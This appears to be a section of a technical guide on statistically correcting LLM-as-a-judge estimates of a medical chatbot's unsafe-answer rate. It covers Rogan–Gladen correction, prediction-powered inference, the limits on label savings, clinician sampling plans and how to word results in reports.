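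The correction is small here because the judge's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, which they wouldn't do for a safer or more dangerous chatbot. If 2% of answers were unsafe, the same judge would flag 6.1%, and if 40% were unsafe, it would flag 27%. The formula recovers the true rate in both cases. Raw totals also understate improvements. If a developer halved the unsafe rate from 10% to 5%, the judge's figure would fall only from 10.5% to 7.75%.

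The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one with no skill. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator, by a factor of 1.8 in the example and by 10 when J is 0.1.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from clinician labels, and small samples give rough estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for this. Leaving aside small adjustments for sample size, it rests on the following variance, where Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity:

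variance = [p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²

Here n is the number of answers the judge has classified, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe answers that clinicians have labelled. Suppose the judge classifies 10,000 answers with the same error rates as before, and clinicians label a random 100, of which 10 are unsafe. The 95% interval for the unsafe rate is then roughly 1% to 19%, a margin of about 9 points either way. A developer who ignored the uncertainty in the error rates would report a margin of about 1.1 points. Having the judge classify more answers would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels.

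The clinicians' labels alone would do better, with a margin of about 6 points if 10 of a random 100 answers were unsafe. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. They tested seven, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The Mayo Clinic judge would also be accurate enough, since by the same formula its error rates would cut the variance by more than half.

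A simulation can produce the interval too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI peer review, used a judge to classify 65,704 pairs as similar or not, after measuring its sensitivity on 70 pairs and its specificity on 94. In each of 10,000 runs, the researchers randomly varied the judge's count of similar pairs, its sensitivity and its specificity, each by as much as its sample size implied, then applied the formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. They resampled whole papers instead of single pairs because pairs from the same paper are not independent. A hospital should resample whole patients for the same reason.

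With very few labels, the formula can give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity estimate for one film dataset was based on 3 labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula also fails when the judge flags nothing, because the corrected rate is then zero or negative whatever the judge's sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an automatic quality check that flagged none of 100 conversations with their company's food-ordering agent, although human reviewers found 23 defects in them.

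### Med-HEAL

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to GPT-4o's judgements of medical answers. Five models answered 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. To measure GPT-4o's errors, three medical students labelled 100 answers from one of the models, BioMistral 7B. By majority vote, 87 were correct and 13 were wrong. GPT-4o accepted 83 of the 87 correct answers and 2 of the 13 wrong ones.

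Correcting with these figures lowered BioMistral's estimated accuracy from 53.8% to 48.1% and raised that of the best model, Qwen3 8B, from 92.4% to 96.3%. These directions make sense because a weak model gives many wrong answers that the judge can mistakenly accept, while a strong model gives many correct answers that the judge can mistakenly reject.

The corrected figures are much less certain than they look. GPT-4o accepted 2 of the 13 wrong answers, so its true rate of accepting wrong answers could be from 2% to 45%. Over that range, BioMistral's corrected accuracy falls from 56% to 17%. The published margin of 5 points leaves out this uncertainty because it only rescales the variation between subsets of the questions. Qwen3's result depends more on how often GPT-4o accepts correct answers. It accepted 83 of 87 (95.4%), but the true rate could be 92%, which would put Qwen3's corrected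 accuracy above 100%.

The labels are also a weak reference standard. The students' agreement (kappa) was 0.287, and one of them was a first-year student with no clinical training. The paper describes the sample as 63 answers that GPT-4o accepted and 37 that it rejected, but its results show 85 and 15. Liao and colleagues also applied error rates measured on BioMistral's answers to four other models, which is valid only if GPT-4o has the same error rates on those models' answers.

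### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's total is off in a random sample that clinicians have labelled, then adjusts the full total by the same amount.

1. The judge reads all 10,000 answers and flags 10.5%.
2. Clinicians label a random 300 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and call 33 (11.0%) unsafe.
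3. The judge flagged 36 of the same 300 (12.0%), so it overstated the rate in the sample by 1.0 point.
4. The developer subtracts that point from 10.5%, which gives 9.5%.

Plain PPI takes the judge's total at full weight, which is too much for a mediocre judge. A tuned version, called PPI++, chooses the weight that minimises the variance. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it amounts to correcting the flagged and passed answers separately. Suppose that 20 of the 36 flagged answers in the sample were unsafe, as were 13 of the 264 passed ones. Applying those shares to all 10,000 answers gives

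10.5% × 20/36 + 89.5% × 13/264 = 10.2%

The table shows the approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the judge in the example when it reads 10,000 answers.

| Random clinician labels | Labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 | ±9.3 | ±5.7 | ±5.0 |
| 300 | ±3.4 | ±5.4 | ±3.4 | ±2.9 |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 | ±1.6 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large random samples, plain PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and tuned PPI is at least as precise as plain PPI. The paper also compares the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes (between 41 and 50) as labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 for tuned PPI. An ordinary interval from the same labels, without any judge,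 would have been about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, and correcting their verdicts seems to have gained nothing over using the labels alone.

Tuned PPI is the better choice when clinicians can label a random sample of the answers being evaluated. Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labels come from a set of answers with a different share of unsafe ones. Suppose the only labels are for an older chatbot that gave unsafe answers 40% of the time, and the judge flagged 27% of all its answers. Plain PPI would add the 13-point difference to the newer chatbot's flagged rate, giving an estimate of 23.5%. Rogan–Gladen would still give the correct 10%, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both chatbots.

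### The factor-of-two limit

The more closely the judge's verdicts track the clinicians', the fewer clinician labels are needed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule that, when the judge has assessed far more answers than the clinicians, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction R², the squared correlation between its verdicts and theirs. R² is 0.29 for the judge in the example, so tuned PPI reduces the number of labels needed by at most 29%. For the Mayo Clinic judge, the published table gives an R² of 0.70. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that a judge is worth using for this purpose if R² is at least 0.4 and too poor if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human labels.

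Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. For a judge that is better than chance, a short argument shows why. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are unsafe answers:

missed unsafe answers + false alarms ≥ missed unsafe answers + correct flags

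False alarms are therefore at least as common as correct flags, so at most half of the flags are right. R² can be written as

R² = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (share of flags that are right + share of passes that are right − 1)

The first factor is at most 1 and the second at most one half, so R² can't exceed one half.

The proof assumes that labels and verdicts are pass-or-fail, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the correction uses only the judge's verdict on each case. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to graded judge scores, but only for PPI. The limit applies to the average unsafe rate, not the judge's sensitivity.

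The judge in the example narrowly avoids the limit, because it is right on 91.5% of answers and the chatbot is safe on 90%. It still saves only 29% of labels, since the theorem gives the maximum saving, not a typical one. The Mayo Clinic judge avoids the limit easily, having made 85 errors on a chatbot that gave 357 faulty answers. The limit also makes savings harder to achieve as chatbots improve. If only 1% of answers are unsafe, a judge must be right more than 99% of the time before it can save more than half of the labels.

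Savings in practice have mostly been smaller than the limit. In tests on exam questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that adding a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts helped less than doubling the number of labels would have, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They report that the gain in earlier studies was rarely more than 50%, equivalent to needing a third fewer labels. The judges they tested are now old, and a current model may do much better on tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing it.

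### How many answers clinicians need to read

To estimate a sensitivity near 0.60 to within 0.10, with 95% confidence, a tester needs

1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.10² ≈ 92 unsafe answers

A margin of error of 0.10 requires about 92 unsafe answers. To find that many, clinicians would have to read about 920 random answers if 10% are unsafe, or about 9,200 if 1% are. Halving the margin to 0.05 would quadruple the number of answers they have to read.

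Clinicians can read fewer answers if the flagged and passed answers are sampled separately. Of the 10,000 answers, the judge flags 1,050 and passes 8,950. Suppose clinicians read 105 flagged answers and find 60 unsafe, then read 560 passed answers and find 25 unsafe. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives 600 unsafe answers among those flagged and about 400 among those passed, so the estimated sensitivity is 600 / 1,000, or 60%. This estimate takes 665 readings and is about as precise as one from 920 answers drawn at random from all 10,000. Without the scaling, the estimate would be 60 / 85, or 71%.

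Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the rare unsafe answers among those the judge passed. A quick second check can help clinicians find them. For example, a drug-database lookup might flag 500 of the passed answers, of which 200 are unsafe. The tester can then have clinicians label a larger share of that group.

| Sampling plan | Flagged by the judge | Passed, picked out by the database | Other passed answers | Total to read |
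|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97 | 46 | 777 | 920 |
| By verdict | 105 | 31 | 529 | 665 |
| By verdict and database | 90 | 64 | 333 | 487 |

The database only guides the sampling here, so its mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The clinicians should receive all the answers shuffled together, because separate batches would reveal the judge's verdicts.

Lawyers use a similar test, called an elusion test, when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents the software discarded as irrelevant to see how many relevant ones it missed. The equivalent here is to read a sample of only the answers the judge passed. The elusion rate, the share of these that are unsafe, is about 4.5%, which amounts to 400 of the 1,000 unsafe answers. If only 1% of all answers were unsafe, the elusion rate would be just 0.4%, even though the judge would still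 miss 40% of the unsafe answers. The tester therefore needs to compare the number of misses with the number of correct flags. Even if a sample of 300 contains no unsafe answers, the rule of three allows an elusion rate of 1%, or about 90 unsafe answers among the 8,950 passed.

### When a correction expires

A correction applies to one judge, one chatbot and one group of patients. If the developer changes the judge's prompt or model, its error rates may change, but the clinician labels remain valid, so the developer can run the new judge on the same labelled answers and recalculate the correction. The developer should keep some labels out of the tuning, because a prompt adjusted until it matches all of them will look more accurate than it is. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the developer should use a fixed version where possible and repeat the run regularly.

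A new chatbot usually requires new labels. Suppose the new version is as safe as the old one but writes longer answers, which lower the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. The judge now flags 15% of answers instead of 10.5%. With 1,000 answers from each version, the difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.0025), although it is entirely due to the judge's error. This is why Arawjo warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge's agreement with people is high. Applying the old correction increases the error, putting the new version's unsafe rate at 18%.

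*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's lead as estimated by two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
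| Tuned PPI, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models turned a small lead into a large deficit, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. PPI got the direction right but exaggerated the lead. The judges were close to useless on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends comparing J across models before sharing a correction, but a shared correction can mislead even when J is similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

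Rogan–Gladen can adjust for a change in how many answers are unsafe, but new patients can also change what makes answers unsafe, which can invalidate the correction even if the chatbot stays the same. Suppose the judge catches 80% of wrong doses but only 20% of dangerous drug interactions. If two thirds of the unsafe answers involve doses and the rest involve interactions, its sensitivity is 60%. On a ward for older patients who take many medicines, those proportions might be reversed, which would lower its sensitivity to 40%. If 10% of answers there were also unsafe, the old correction would put the figure at 6.4%.

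### Wording for reports

A report should claim only what its comparison can support. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | "The judge repeats its own verdict on 97% of cases." |
| Labels from the same model | "The judge agrees with labels written by the same model on 95% of cases." |
| Other AI judges | "The judge agrees with two other AI judges on 88% of cases." |
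| Drug database | "The judge agrees with the database on 90% of covered claims. The database covers 60% of claims." |
| Planted errors | "The judge caught all 100 planted dosing errors (miss rate up to 3%) and flagged 6 of 100 sound texts." |
| One clinician | "The judge agrees with one clinician on 91% of cases." |
| Panel of clinicians | "The judge's sensitivity against blinded clinicians is 60%, and its specificity is 95%." |

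It is best to avoid the word "accuracy" in every row but the last, because readers will assume that someone knew the right answers. When a report gives an unsafe rate, Fiedler recommends stating whether it is raw or corrected, which method the researchers used, how many labels it is based on, whether those labels come from the same model, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. If J is low, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than choose the correction that gives the best result.

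For the 920 random answers in the example, a full statement might read: "Three clinicians who had not seen the judge's verdicts labelled 920 answers, chosen at random from those that version 2 of the chatbot gave to adult outpatients in March. The judge flagged 55 of the 92 unsafe answers (60%, 95% interval 50–69%) and passed 787 of the 828 safe ones (95%, interval 93–96%). We have not tested the judge on other versions or other patients."
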